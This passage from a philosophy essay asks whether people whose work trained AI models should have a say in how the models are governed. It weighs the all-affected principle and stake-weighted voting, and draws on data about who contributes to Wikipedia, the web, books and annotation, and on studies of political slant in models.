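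A worldwide electorate is less far-fetched for a model that people use in most countries than for a town council. But Goodin's reading also includes Petra again, since some possible decision about the model could affect her. If the exclusive version excludes only people whom no possible decision could affect, it excludes almost nobody, and contributors would keep their claim but share that status with a billion other people.

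Dahl's sentence was also about governments, and AI companies are private. In *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue that the reasons behind the principle apply beyond formal political decisions, because it can be equally wrong to deny people influence over other exercises of power that affect them. Their example is the Gates Foundation's spending of about $100 million on AIDS treatment in Botswana. According to Fung and Gray, deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant and maternal mortality rose, and some critics blame the foundation's higher pay for drawing doctors and nurses away from primary care. A mother who lost her baby might never have dealt with the foundation. If the critics are right about Botswana, it is hard to see why private ownership alone should deny people a say in decisions that affect them.

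### Power in proportion to stakes

Someone who would lose her livelihood and someone who would notice a slight change in a chatbot's manners both count as affected, but it seems wrong to give them the same say. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes. They define a person's stake as the difference the choice between the options makes to her interests, meaning how well her life goes and not just her finances. Feeling strongly about a decision isn't enough to give her a stake in it. Equal votes are a special case, suitable for general elections because citizens' stakes in those are roughly equal. Someone with no stake gets no formal power, so the proposal works like the strict version with weights added.

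Brighouse and Fleurbaey give three arguments for distributing power in proportion to people's stakes in a decision. One appeals to equal respect, which people usually invoke in favour of one person, one vote. They reply that the usual argument rests on an unstated assumption that stakes are equal. When stakes are blatantly unequal, equal votes fail to respect people with a great deal to lose, because they put them under the control of people who hardly care.

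They also appeal to autonomy. A person should decide alone on matters that concern only her, and by extension, the more a shared decision concerns her, the larger her part in it should be. Angell and Huseby, who base their own view on autonomy, give an example with three voters and three proposals. Each voter has a large stake in a different proposal, which she favours, and a small stake in each of the other two, which she opposes. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If votes are weighted by stakes, and each voter's large stake outweighs the other two voters' small ones, all three pass and everybody gets what matters most to her.

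John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this because knowledge "does not by itself confer any right to represent others' interests". By their reasoning, a painter shouldn't get extra votes on how an image generator is governed just because she knows more about pictures. She may still persuade other voters, and her influence is legitimate if they accept her reasons.

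### The weighted-majority theorem

Let Iᵢ(x) be a number for how well person *i* fares under option *x*. A function f converts these numbers so that a gain for a badly off person counts for more than the same gain for someone well off. (In mathematical terms, f is increasing and concave. The square root is one such function.) By this standard, which philosophers call prioritarian, the better of two options is the one with the higher total:

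W(x) = Σ f(Iᵢ(x)), summed over every person *i*

When people vote between *x* and *y*, give each of them a vote with the weight

wᵢ = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

If everyone votes for the option under which she fares better, the option with the higher W wins. This is because the votes for *x* add up to what some people would gain, in f-adjusted terms, from having *x* instead of *y*, and the votes for *y* add up to what others would lose. So *x* wins when the gains exceed the losses, which is when W(x) is higher than W(y).

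Suppose that one illustrator and three users vote on whether a model may imitate her style. If imitation is banned, her welfare is 9 and each user's is 16. If it is allowed, hers drops to 4 and each user's rises to 18. If each vote counts equally, imitation wins by three votes to one. If each vote is weighted by the difference between the voter's two welfare levels, imitation still wins, by 6 to 5. If the weight is instead the difference between the square roots of those levels, the illustrator's vote weighs 3 − 2 = 1 and each user's weighs about 4.24 − 4 = 0.24, so imitation loses by 0.73 to 1.

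The rule also avoids the Condorcet paradox, which can arise under ordinary majority voting when one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. W assigns each option a single number, so its ranking can't form a cycle.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. Someone must be able to measure how well people fare and compare one person's gains with another's. Everyone must vote according to her interests, without mistakes. The weights must be worked out separately for every pair of options, because a person's stake depends on the options. An author may have a large stake in whether she gets a fee at all, and almost none in whether it is £100 or £101. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that this is difficult and offer the principle as a guideline.

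Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that officials who know people's interests well enough to weight their votes still need to hold the vote, because knowing how much a choice matters to someone doesn't tell them which way she would vote. This is plausible for artists. A licence to train on their work clearly matters to them, but some would welcome it and others would refuse at any price.

Angell and Huseby object that f contains a theory of justice, which somebody has to choose before the vote, although people disagree about justice and normally settle such disagreements by voting. The illustrator's case supports this objection, since taking the square root reversed the result. They also claim that, on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's account, a man whom a decision barely affects could have a bigger stake than a woman whose life plans depend on it, merely because he is slightly worse off than justice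 requires. This looks like a misreading, because his weight in the theorem is the difference between the options for him, which stays small unless f is extremely steep.

### Stakes in the two decisions

In the council example, suppose each of the 1,000 contributors has a stake of 10 in the licensing decision and each of the million other people has a stake of 0.005. These figures, like the others in the example, are invented. The contributors' stakes add up to 10,000 and everyone else's to 5,000, so contributors hold two thirds of the votes. If everyone has a stake of 1 in the behaviour decision, contributors hold about 0.1% of the votes, the same share as if everyone had one vote.

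Goodin and Ana Tanasoca prefer a different rule, which Angell and Huseby describe and reject. Under this rule, everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect her in proportion to her stakes. If these were the only two decisions, a contributor would put about 91 percent of her voting power into licensing, and each of the others would put in about 0.5 percent of hers.

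| Rule | Contributors' share of the licensing decision | Contributors' share of the behaviour decision |
|---|---|---|
| Only contributors vote | 100% | 100% |
| One vote each for everyone affected | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Votes proportional to stakes | 67% | 0.1% |
| Equal total power, spread by stake | 15% | 0.01% |

The affected-interests principle can therefore favour contributors. If votes were proportional to stakes, contributors would control the use of their own works but have almost no special influence over the model's moral opinions. This seems close to the right answer, and it doesn't depend on what contributors deserve or own. They would have a larger say on licensing because they have more to gain or lose from it. A photographer who had never contributed, but whose pictures the company wanted next, would have a similar stake and therefore a similar say.

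However, this result is sensitive to small changes in the estimated stakes. If the other people's stake in licensing were 0.01 instead of 0.005, contributors would hold exactly half the votes, and at 0.02 they would hold a third. Nobody can measure human interests that precisely. The result also depends on which options are being compared. Users may hardly care whether authors get a high fee or a low one, but they may care a good deal if the alternative to a licence is no new model.

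Weighting by stakes doesn't make the voters more like the public, either. Group A supplies 700 of the contributors and 150,000 of the other people, so it holds 7,000 + 750 = 7,750 of the 15,000 licensing votes, or 52%. If its members vote together, they win, despite being about 15% of the people. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have no reason to object to this in itself, since most of the people with large stakes happen to belong to Group A. Weighting can also leave some voters with no power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention a voter with one vote who can never change the result because the three other voters have two votes each. If all the contributors voted together on licensing, the other million people would be in the same position.

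Investors complicate this view too, as they did when votes depended on contribution. A shareholder who would lose millions if authors won a high fee also has interests at stake. Angell and Huseby consider the general worry that rich people would get more votes, and reply that the amount of money at stake is a poor guide to the strength of an interest. They suggest that autonomy matters more for those who have little of it, so a few poor people who would lose a site important to their way of life could outweigh a billionaire with one investment among many. An illustrator who stands to lose her trade could similarly argue that her interest is stronger than the shareholder's. Angell and Huseby admit that rich people would sometimes end up with more influence than poor people.

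### Decisions that belong to one person

Nozick attacked the principle in a section of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* called "Having a Say Over What Affects You". In one of his examples, four men propose marriage to a woman. Her answer will greatly affect all of them, yet nobody thinks that the five should vote on whom she marries. He also asked whether the musicians whose jobs depended on the conductor Arturo Toscanini had a right to a say in whether he retired. In another example, a man lends out his bus for a year and the borrowers come to depend on it, but they do not gain a say in whether he may have it back.

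Weighted votes don't solve the problem. Stilz (2024) points out in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* that the woman would get the largest share of the votes, but her suitors would still get some, and it's implausible that they should have any. The woman owes them consideration and should perhaps break the news gently. Stilz holds that people have rights to make certain choices about their own lives without asking anyone, and that these rights, within limits that justice sets, come before any principle about affected interests.

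Nozick's cases support an artist who refuses to license her pictures. Her refusal may disappoint users and cost the company money, but that alone doesn't give either of them a say in it, just as the suitors have none. A novelist who licensed a book for one model and won't license it for the next is like the owner of the bus, and she can refuse without showing that her stake is the largest.

Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, defends the principle by narrowing it to essential interests, which are those in developing one's abilities and governing one's own life. Letting the suitors vote would override the woman's interest in governing her life, which democracy exists to protect. Stilz doubts that this works, because a suitor surely has the same kind of interest in marrying the person he loves. Warren's better point may be that people can also have a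 say by arguing, protesting, forming associations or going to court, so being affected doesn't always have to entitle them to a vote.

Stilz extends Nozick's argument from individuals to organisations. In 2016, Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants. The decision mattered to them, and they outnumbered the university's students and staff, so if they had voted on admissions, they would probably have admitted themselves. Stilz still thinks the choice belongs to Harvard, provided it doesn't discriminate unjustly. Likewise, she thinks the Navajo Nation alone should decide whether its elementary schools teach in English or Navajo, even though the decision affects textbook salesmen and English teachers elsewhere.

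An AI company could use this argument to claim that its model's behaviour is its own business. Defenders of the objection should be wary of agreeing, because if the company is like Harvard, neither contributors nor the affected public, for whom the objectors speak, has a right to vote on that behaviour. The comparison is doubtful, since a model that millions of people consult on moral questions affects outsiders' lives more than a university's admissions office does. But to explain why the company's freedom should not extend to the model's behaviour, objectors would need an account of what justice requires of companies, and the affected-interests principle does not provide one.

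### Why should being affected earn a say?

In "Have I a right to a voice in decisions that affect my life?" (1971), the American philosopher Carl Cohen criticised the idea that everyone a decision concerns should take part in making it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that most of his argument is against giving everyone concerned *equal* power, which they don't want either. If they read him correctly, his argument is a reason to accept unequal weights.

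Other critics doubt that being affected is what grounds a claim to a say. Miklósi, in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* (2012), argues that when it seems wrong for a decision to affect people who have no part in it, the wrong can lie wholly in inequality rather than in their exclusion. Two illustrators of equal standing who compete for commissions affect each other's incomes, but neither needs a vote on the other's prices. The parties are unequal when one is a company that can set terms for thousands of authors. On this view, the problem is the company's dominance, which collective bargaining or competition law might cure without giving anyone a vote on the model.

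Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen go further in *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* (2021). They ask why being affected by a decision should give someone a right to take part in it, and they reject the three answers they find in the literature: that a say protects her interests, lets her govern herself, or increases welfare. They then consider two answers of their own, equal relations and fairness, and reject those as well. They conclude that we should withhold belief in the principle or look for a reason that nobody has yet identified.

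Stilz's examples show how two of the usual answers can fail. Suppose smoke from factories in Peru blows into Bolivia. If the two countries hold a joint vote, 30 million Peruvians who want to keep their jobs can outvote 10 million Bolivians who want clean air. The Bolivians then have a say that doesn't protect their interests. An international commission that heard their complaints and let them appeal might protect them better without giving them a vote. Stilz allows that some voting scheme could do better than a simple majority. Weighted votes, for example, might help if the smoke harms Bolivians much more than limiting it would harm Peruvians.

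As for self-government, Stilz imagines a large group of friends at a restaurant who vote on what each of them will eat. Someone who picks her own meal governs herself better than someone who has one vote among many on everyone's meals. In the behaviour decision, a user has one vote in 1,001,000, which doesn't give her control over how the model talks to her. A setting that let her choose between verdicts and summaries would give her more control, at least until somebody else's choice affected her.

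If being affected doesn't earn a say, the objection loses the moral principle that makes it attractive. That alone doesn't establish contributors' claim, because they still have to explain how a claim to reward becomes a claim to authority. But objectors have a similar problem, and it seems unfair for them to demand that explanation while taking for granted that being affected earns a say.

The political philosopher Laura Valentini, whose view Fung and Gray summarise, thinks that she was entitled to some influence over the Brexit referendum, although she was living in Britain as a non-citizen and had no vote. She bases this claim on her contribution to the cooperative arrangements that sustain the country, not on how greatly the referendum affected her. She argues that people who take part in such arrangements should help to decide on changes to them. Wikipedia's editors and a model's regular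 annotators might claim something similar. A novelist whose books a developer scraped would find this harder to claim, because she never joined a cooperative arrangement with the developer and may not want one.

### People who are subject to a decision

On a rival view, the all-subjected principle, people should have a say in a decision only if they are subject to it. This means that a law or another authority binds them, usually with the threat of force. Fung and Gray trace the idea to Locke and Rousseau, who thought that a government needs a special justification for commanding people. Giving them political rights is part of that justification. A rule that only reduces a foreign exporter's sales affects her without commanding her, so she gets no vote on it.

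This principle leaves most people who never use a model without a say in how the company runs it. An illustrator may lose half her commissions to an image generator, but the company has given her no orders. Users have a slightly better case, since they must accept the company's terms, but they can usually leave. Brighouse and Fleurbaey regard the freedom to leave as a reasonable substitute for a vote in large, anonymous groups, as long as the decision doesn't have to fit people's interests in complicated ways. This substitute isn't available to people who never subscribed.

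Some people who never use a chatbot are still subject to decisions that others make with one. Suppose a government office uses a model to decide who gets housing benefit. The decision binds the claimant, so she should have a vote in choosing the government that adopted the model. It is much less clear that she should also have a vote in the company that built it. She might have a strong claim to one under the affected-interests principle if the company's choices determine whether people like her get somewhere to live.

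Warren objects that the all-subjected principle gets its tidy answers by concentrating on states, while many of the forces that shape people's lives come from markets, companies and other countries. Warren also objects that it treats democracy mainly as protection against illegitimate power and neglects what people can achieve by acting together. *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) finds serious difficulties even in the best account of what it means to be subject to the law, and suggests treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the affected-interests principle, which must supplement it in any case.

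The all-subjected principle gives authors' claims some support. When a parliament decides whether developers may train on books without asking, it decides whether authors have a legal right to refuse. A British novelist is plainly subject to British copyright law, and she already votes for Parliament on the same terms as her readers. A Kenyan novelist whose books a British company uses under that law has no vote there. Frazer mentions a parallel argument that border controls coerce outsiders as well as affecting them, so outsiders have a right to help make immigration policy. The Kenyan novelist's case is weaker than the migrant's because no one physically stops her from doing anything. British law would only leave her without protection, and whether that makes her subject to it is open to dispute.

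## What "unrepresentative" means and how unrepresentative contributors are

If having contributed earned people a vote on AI models, the Kenyan novelist would get one on the British company's model. Her neighbours in Nairobi, who have published nothing, might not be pleased. They could object that she isn't much like them, that she wants other things from a model than they do, or that nobody chose her to decide for them. And if a writers' association in London cast the vote for her, she could raise the same objections against the association. People use the word "unrepresentative" for all of these complaints:

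1. Contributors differ from the people a model affects in background, such as sex, age, language or country.
2. Contributors differ from those people in values or interests.
3. Nobody outside the group authorised contributors to act for everyone else.
4. The people who speak for contributors differ from contributors at large.

A difference in background matters to a vote mainly when it goes with a difference in what people want. In the running example, Group A makes up 70% of contributors and 15% of the other people affected. Suppose that 60% of people in Group A want the model to give verdicts on contested moral questions, against 40% of people outside it, and that contributors think like the rest of their group. Then 54% of contributors want verdicts, but only 43% of everyone else does. The gap of 11 points is the gap in composition multiplied by the gap in opinion:

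(0.70 − 0.15) × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.11

That is enough to reverse the result. If the groups' opinions had differed by only two points, the same lopsided composition would have moved the vote by about one point, a shift few people would care about.

Contributors may often think differently from the rest of their demographic group. People who write encyclopedia articles without pay may be unusual in ways that census categories don't capture, so contributors could match the public on sex, age and country and still want different things. They differ from the public on the licence fee simply because they would receive it.

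### Resembling people and acting for them

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), including resemblance and the authority to act for others. John Adams meant resemblance when he wanted an assembly to be "in miniature an exact portrait of the people at large". Pitkin traced the idea of representation as authority to Thomas Hobbes.

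Pitkin thought neither resemblance nor authority was enough. An assembly has to make decisions as well as resemble the public, and voters can hold its members to account for what they do but not for who they are. Authority doesn't guarantee that a representative will do any good for the people who gave it to her. In Pitkin's view, representing people means acting in their interests while staying responsive to their wishes. By that standard, an annotator could represent chatbot users well without being anything like them, if they had some way to tell her when she got it wrong.

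In 1999, Jane Mansbridge, another American political theorist, asked whether black people should represent black people and women represent women, and answered with "a contingent yes". She argued that a shared background helps most when a group has reason to distrust outsiders, or when its interests are "uncrystallized", meaning the issue is too new for candidates to have taken positions on it. Representatives then have to improvise, and those who have lived like their voters will more often guess correctly what those voters want. How a chatbot should talk about abortion is a fairly uncrystallised issue, so Mansbridge's argument gives some support to the complaint about background in behaviour decisions. It gives less support in licensing decisions, because authors have long asked for payment and permission.

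Mansbridge thought an assembly should match the public in the respects that bear on its decisions, not in every respect. In her example, left-handed people need to be represented when the decision concerns the design of surgical instruments. Anyone who calls contributors unrepresentative therefore has to say in which respects, and why those respects bear on the decision.

*How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) applies a similar distinction to AI. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to influence how models behave. Most teams recruited samples meant to match some population. One team, Inclusive AI, instead worked with disabled people in the United States and people from the Global South. Moats and Ganguly point out that these participants were not statistically representative, but that including them corrected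 a gap in political representation, because developers seldom hear from such people. They suggest that communities could also choose their own representatives, who need not form a fair sample of any population.

People also often represent others without authorisation. The political theorist Michael Saward, in *The Representative Claim* (2010), treats representation as a claim made to an audience, which may accept or reject it. One of his examples is the singer Bono, who said he represented Africans with no voice and admitted they hadn't asked him to. Wendy Salkin argues in *Speaking for Others* (2024) that someone becomes an informal representative when an audience treats her as speaking for a group, whether or not she wants the role. Colleagues of the only woman at a meeting may take her opinion as the women's view. Since she can then harm other women, for instance by getting their wishes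 wrong, she acquires duties towards them.

Lack of authorisation is a much more serious complaint against a contributor's vote than against her statement. If a minister quotes one illustrator's refusal to license her drawings as evidence of what illustrators want, then on Salkin's account the illustrator becomes an informal representative of the others, even though she was speaking only for herself. The others didn't authorise her, but that doesn't show she did anything wrong, and she can't bind them. A contributor who sits on a council can say just as sincerely that she votes only for herself, but the result would apply to a million people who didn't elect her.

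A writers' association may have a good claim to speak for professional novelists, because its members have authorised it. But a teenager whose fan fiction went into the same training set never joined, and might be delighted for a model to learn from their work. The complaint that spokespeople don't represent all contributors therefore applies even to licensing decisions, where contributors otherwise have their strongest claim.

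### The over-representation ratio

A simple way to measure a difference in background is to divide a group's share of contributors by its share of a comparison population. A ratio of 1 is an exact match. Group A makes up 70% of contributors and 15% of the comparison population, so its ratio is about 4.7. For everyone else, the ratio is 30% ÷ 85%, or about 0.35. A member of Group A is therefore about 13 times as likely as someone outside it to be a contributor (4.7 ÷ 0.35).

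The ratios multiply when one group draws its spokespeople from another. If Group A makes up 70% of contributors but 90% of the active members of a contributors' association, it is over-represented in the association by 90% ÷ 70%, or about 1.3, compared with contributors. Compared with the public, the ratio is 4.7 × 1.3, or about 6. An association can therefore worsen the mismatch with the public even if its active members are reasonably similar to its membership as a whole.

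The ratio has a ceiling, because no group can exceed 100% of contributors. A group that makes up half the population can't have a ratio above 2, while a group that makes up 1% could have a ratio as high as 100. So a ratio of 1.6 for men can reflect a more lopsided mix of contributors than a ratio of 5 for some small nationality.

### Who the contributors are

Wikipedia probably has the best figures, because the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts it, surveys its editors every two years in *Community Insights*. The 2024 survey ran from March to April. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) reports that 80% of editors identified as men, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse (they could choose more than one answer). Among American editors, 3% were black, compared with 14.2% of the American population, and 3.2% were Hispanic, compared with 19.5%.

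The previous survey found nearly the same split between men and women, 80% to 13%, according to Wiki Education's *Diversifying Wikipedia's U.S. editors* (2023). It put black editors at 1.1% of Americans who edit, so their share has apparently almost tripled, though much of the rise could be chance because the numbers are so small. The next survey went out on 16 April 2026, and in June the Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Insights 2026* plan still listed the analysis as a later stage. These percentages describe editors rather than edits, and a few editors write far more than the rest.

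People also choose whether to answer such surveys. Hill and Shaw (2013), in *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited*, estimated how much this matters. In a 2008 survey that anyone could opt into, women were 12.7% of editors and only 39.9% of American readers. A properly sampled Pew Research Center survey less than two months later found that women were 49% of American readers, so women must have been less willing to answer the first survey. Hill and Shaw estimated how likely different kinds of readers were to respond and gave more weight to those who rarely did. If editors skip surveys in the same pattern as readers, women's share of editors rises from 12.7% to 16.1% worldwide and from 17.8% to 22.7% in the United States, a substantial correction that still leaves most of the gap.

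For the wider web, researchers mostly have to count pages instead of people. Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that copies web pages for anyone to use, and many training sets start from its archives. Its April 2026 crawl contains about 2.19 billion pages, by Hugging Face's count. In the crawls of the past few years, software has identified English as the main language of more than 40% of pages. About 18% of humanity speaks English, and about 5% speaks it as a first language, so English is over-represented by a factor of more than 2 relative to all its speakers and more than 8 relative to its native speakers. By contrast, Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated analysis, puts Gujarati at 0.0127% of pages. Around 65 million people, or about 0.8% of humanity, speak Gujarati natively, so its share of pages is roughly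 0.016 times its native speakers' share of the population.

These figures are rough because software can mistake one language for another. In February 2026, Common Crawl and its partners released *CommonLID*, a set of web texts in 109 languages, to test how well software identifies them. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* gives a more familiar figure, with English on 49.5% of websites in August 2026, but it counts sites rather than pages in a training archive. Pimienta (2026), in *A Meta Conversation with AI*, complains that chatbots repeat such widely promoted figures instead of sounder but less visible ones. The dispute matters for describing the web, but a model learns from the pages its developer collected, even if they differ greatly from the web as a whole.

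Language is also weak evidence of where authors live, since a page in English may come from Lagos or Mumbai. Web addresses often don't show this either. In one crawl from 2025, Common Crawl found about 55% of addresses on generic domains such as .com, which could belong to anyone anywhere. A page may also come from a company's marketing department or have no identifiable author.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 Pew survey in which 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. The survey is old, but many of the posts that models learned from are too. Reddit users posted the links used to build WebText before 2018, so a 2016 survey describes those users better than a new one would. However, the survey included people who only read Reddit, and they may differ from people who post.

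*Just How White Is the Book Industry?* (So and Wezerek, 2020) identified the race of the writers of 7,124 works of fiction that large English-language publishers brought out between 1950 and 2018. White authors wrote 95% of them, and 89% of those from 2018, when about 60% of Americans were white and not Hispanic. This method avoids bias from who chooses to answer a survey, but it depends on researchers classifying authors correctly, and it leaves out small presses and self-published books. The economist Joel Waldfogel estimates that women wrote about a fifth of new American books in 1970 and more than half by 2020. New authors are therefore much closer to the public in sex than in race, but a training set covering a century of books would still contain far more by men.

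Publishers often negotiate AI licences for these authors. Book Riot reports that 72.5% of publishing staff identified as white in a survey that began in January 2023 and had a 36% response rate. This is some evidence about the people who act for authors, but not about the terms they would accept.

Programmers are the most male group. In GitHub's 2017 *Open Source Survey*, 95% of respondents were men and 3% were women. GitHub hosts much of the public code that models train on. It invited most of the respondents at random from visitors to open-source projects, though people could ignore the invitation. In the programming forum Stack Overflow's 2022 survey, which anyone could take, about 92% of more than 70,000 respondents were men. More than a fifth of professional programmers in the United States were women when GitHub did its survey, so people who publish code differ from programmers generally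 as well as from the public.

Developers have published very little about their annotators. The best-known figures come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes the OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and 19 of them filled in a voluntary questionnaire. Of the respondents, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Nearly three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. With so few respondents, one person more or less would change any of these figures by about five percentage points.

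| Group | Share of contributors | Share of comparison population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men among Wikipedia editors, 2024 | 80% | about 50% of humanity | 1.6 |
| Black people among American Wikipedia editors, 2024 | 3% | 14.2% of Americans | 0.2 |
| White authors of fiction from large publishers, 2018 | 89% | about 60% of Americans | 1.5 |
| Men among open-source programmers, 2017 | 95% | about 50% of humanity | 1.9 |
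| Filipinos among OpenAI's annotators, 2022 | 22% | about 1.4% of humanity | 16 |

The ratio of 16 is based on about four people. Even so, the table suggests that different groups of contributors are unrepresentative in different ways. The annotators came largely from countries that supply few Wikipedia editors or American novelists. The way a contributors' electorate leaned would depend heavily on who qualified for it. If everyone had one vote, 40 annotators would be far outnumbered by the users of any large forum.

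### Representative of whom?

Rich Skrenta, who runs Common Crawl, lists making its dataset "representative of the open web" among the organisation's values (Skrenta (2026), *Q2 2026 Update*). Common Crawl also started a project in 2024 to address the "overrepresentation of English-language content". Both aims are reasonable, but no dataset could meet both. English speakers publish more of the web, so even a perfect copy of it would contain too much English to match humanity.

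Any claim about contributors also depends on which group they are compared with. Under the affected-interests principle, that group is everyone the decision affects. Users are easier to count, but counting only users leaves out someone whose housing claim goes through a model she has never heard of, and no survey covers people like her. Comparing contributors with all of humanity would include her, but also many people the model may barely affect.

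Users also change faster than contributors do. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified users by first name. Among those with identifiable names, about 80% had typically masculine ones in the first months after the November 2022 launch, but only 48% did by June 2025. About 80% of Wikipedia's editors were men throughout, so they looked like a fair sample of ChatGPT's users at the start and a very poor one less than three years later. If the comparison is with Wikipedia's own readers, about 63% of whom were men in a 2023 Wikimedia Foundation survey, the ratio for men falls from 1.6 to 1.3.

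Authors, subjects and readers can also differ from one another. The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's community newspaper, quotes research on the Welsh edition, which found that most biographies are about women and most Welsh speakers are women, but most of the edition's readers are men.

### Whether the skew reaches the model

The objection looks more urgent if contributors' opinions already dominate the models, because a vote would add to that influence. But their opinions can dominate only if their backgrounds affect what they write, developers train on that writing, and the effect survives later training.

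What contributors write can depend only loosely on who they are. The Signpost (2026) describes research in which women, in the population studied, were 25% more likely than men to have a Wikipedia biography in 2024. Editors affiliated with the volunteer project Women in Red had written 78 of the 163 women's biographies created since 2015. This small organised group changed the coverage in one area without changing the overall make-up of the editors. The same change has not happened everywhere, since only about 20% of biographies on the English Wikipedia as a whole are of women.

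Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made the classic attempt to measure the opinions of the models themselves, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They gave nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and compared the answers with those of Americans in 60 demographic groups. For each question, they calculated

similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here *N* is the number of ordered answer options, and *W* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one set of answers has to move, and how far, to match the other. Suppose people split evenly between "strongly agree" and "agree" on a four-point scale, while the model always answers "strongly agree". Half of the model's answers have to move one step, so *W* is 0.5 and the similarity is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83.

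On average across all the questions, the models' answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. All the models matched the views of certain groups poorly, such as people over 65 and widowed people.

Similarly, *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT's answers to the World Values Survey with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70. One would expect this pattern if a model absorbed the outlook of the people who write most of the English-language web, but also if an American company trained it to behave in ways that Americans find acceptable.

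Developers replaced those models long ago, but some newer results are similar. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) showed more than 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Participants judged nearly all the models to lean left, and Democrats also saw a slant, though a smaller one. Participants saw less slant when the researchers gave the models a one-line instruction to be neutral, so the models' answers aren't a very firm record of what millions of authors thought.

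A single set of multiple-choice answers is weak evidence of a model's opinions. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) cites several studies in which models' answers to opinion questions changed considerably with the wording, so researchers may find different opinions in the same model.

Other researchers have recently tested whether models can express the opinions of particular groups when asked. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), researchers had GPT, Llama and Qwen models answer as people with different backgrounds. For every characteristic they tested, including religion, sex and education, more than 60% of the pairs of simulated groups differed in attitude. But the researchers counted quite small differences, and the simulated differences between Hindus and Catholics, for example, may not match the real ones. *Necessary for What?* (2026) compares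 14 models with real survey respondents and finds that the models made groups look more alike than they are. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but reduced or even reversed differences in attitude, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. So a model can misrepresent a minority's opinions even when the minority's writing is in the training data.

### Authors, annotators and developers

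If a model favours some people's opinions, the choice of whose writing it was trained on is only one possible cause. Researchers can try to separate the causes by comparing a base model, which has only been through pre-training, with a version the developer trained further.

Pre-training text does affect a model's politics. In *From Pretraining Data to Political Biases*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained existing models further on partisan news articles or partisan Reddit posts. The models generally shifted towards the politics of the text. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers chose the text and kept the rest of the training the same.

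Later training can alter or reverse the effects of pre-training. In Santurkar and colleagues' study, the base models' answers were closest to those of Americans who were moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Catholic. The answers of models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback were closer to those of liberal, well-educated, wealthier and non-religious Americans. One of these models gave Joe Biden an approval rating of about 99%, higher than any large group of authors or annotators would give him. David Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) reports a similar contrast. Most of the 24 conversational models he tested came out left of centre, while five base models came out near the middle, although the base models' answers were often too incoherent to be good evidence. He could also move a model left or right with a modest amount of extra training.

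*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of newer Mistral, Llama and Qwen models, including how positively they write about different religions. In all five pairs, the base model wrote less positively about Islam than about Christianity, and instruction tuning narrowed or closed the gap. For atheism, the gap was much larger to begin with, and tuning widened it in every pair. Part of that may come from words such as "denial", which are hard to avoid in text about atheism. But because tuning moved the two gaps in opposite directions, it is hard to argue that later training simply removes the original writers' biases or leaves them in place.

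Annotators might seem responsible for whatever changes at this stage. Santurkar and colleagues noted that OpenAI's later models resembled groups that fitted the profile of the annotators Ouyang and colleagues surveyed, who were young and well educated. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 21 models from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and found that which models ranked highest depended partly on whose ratings they counted.

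However, Ouyang and colleagues also report that OpenAI had applicants label sensitive material and rank answers, and preferred those who agreed with its own researchers. It then gave them written instructions. A developer can also replace most human ratings by having a second model check answers against written principles, which is called constitutional AI. According to Moats and Ganguly, most of OpenAI's ten teams had this approach in mind. Whoever writes the instructions or principles has more control than the people who apply them. So the opinions a model expresses are poor evidence of how its annotators would vote if the company asked them, and worse evidence of how the millions of people who wrote its training text would vote.

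## Whether the objection confuses two grounds

The objection's second premise, that contributors do not represent the people whom AI models affect, is true on most understandings of "represent". The first premise is harder to judge. It says that a group's claim to a say in a decision is good only if the group represents the people whom the decision affects. Whether that is believable depends on what the critic has in mind, and there are four possibilities:

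1. Contributors claim some share in the decision because of what they put in.
2. Contributors claim authority to decide alone, for everyone.
3. Contributors claim to stand for human culture, because the models learned from it.
4. The critic says openly that people have a claim to a say only if the decision affects them, whatever they may have contributed.

### A share in the decision

Suppose twelve retired couples pay for a village hall and spend two summers building it. A committee of nine will decide when the playgroup can meet and how late music can play, and the couples ask for two of the seats. A neighbour might refuse because she thinks the whole village should elect the committee. But if she refuses because the couples are all retired, she has misunderstood their request, since they asked as the people who built the hall and not on behalf of the young families.

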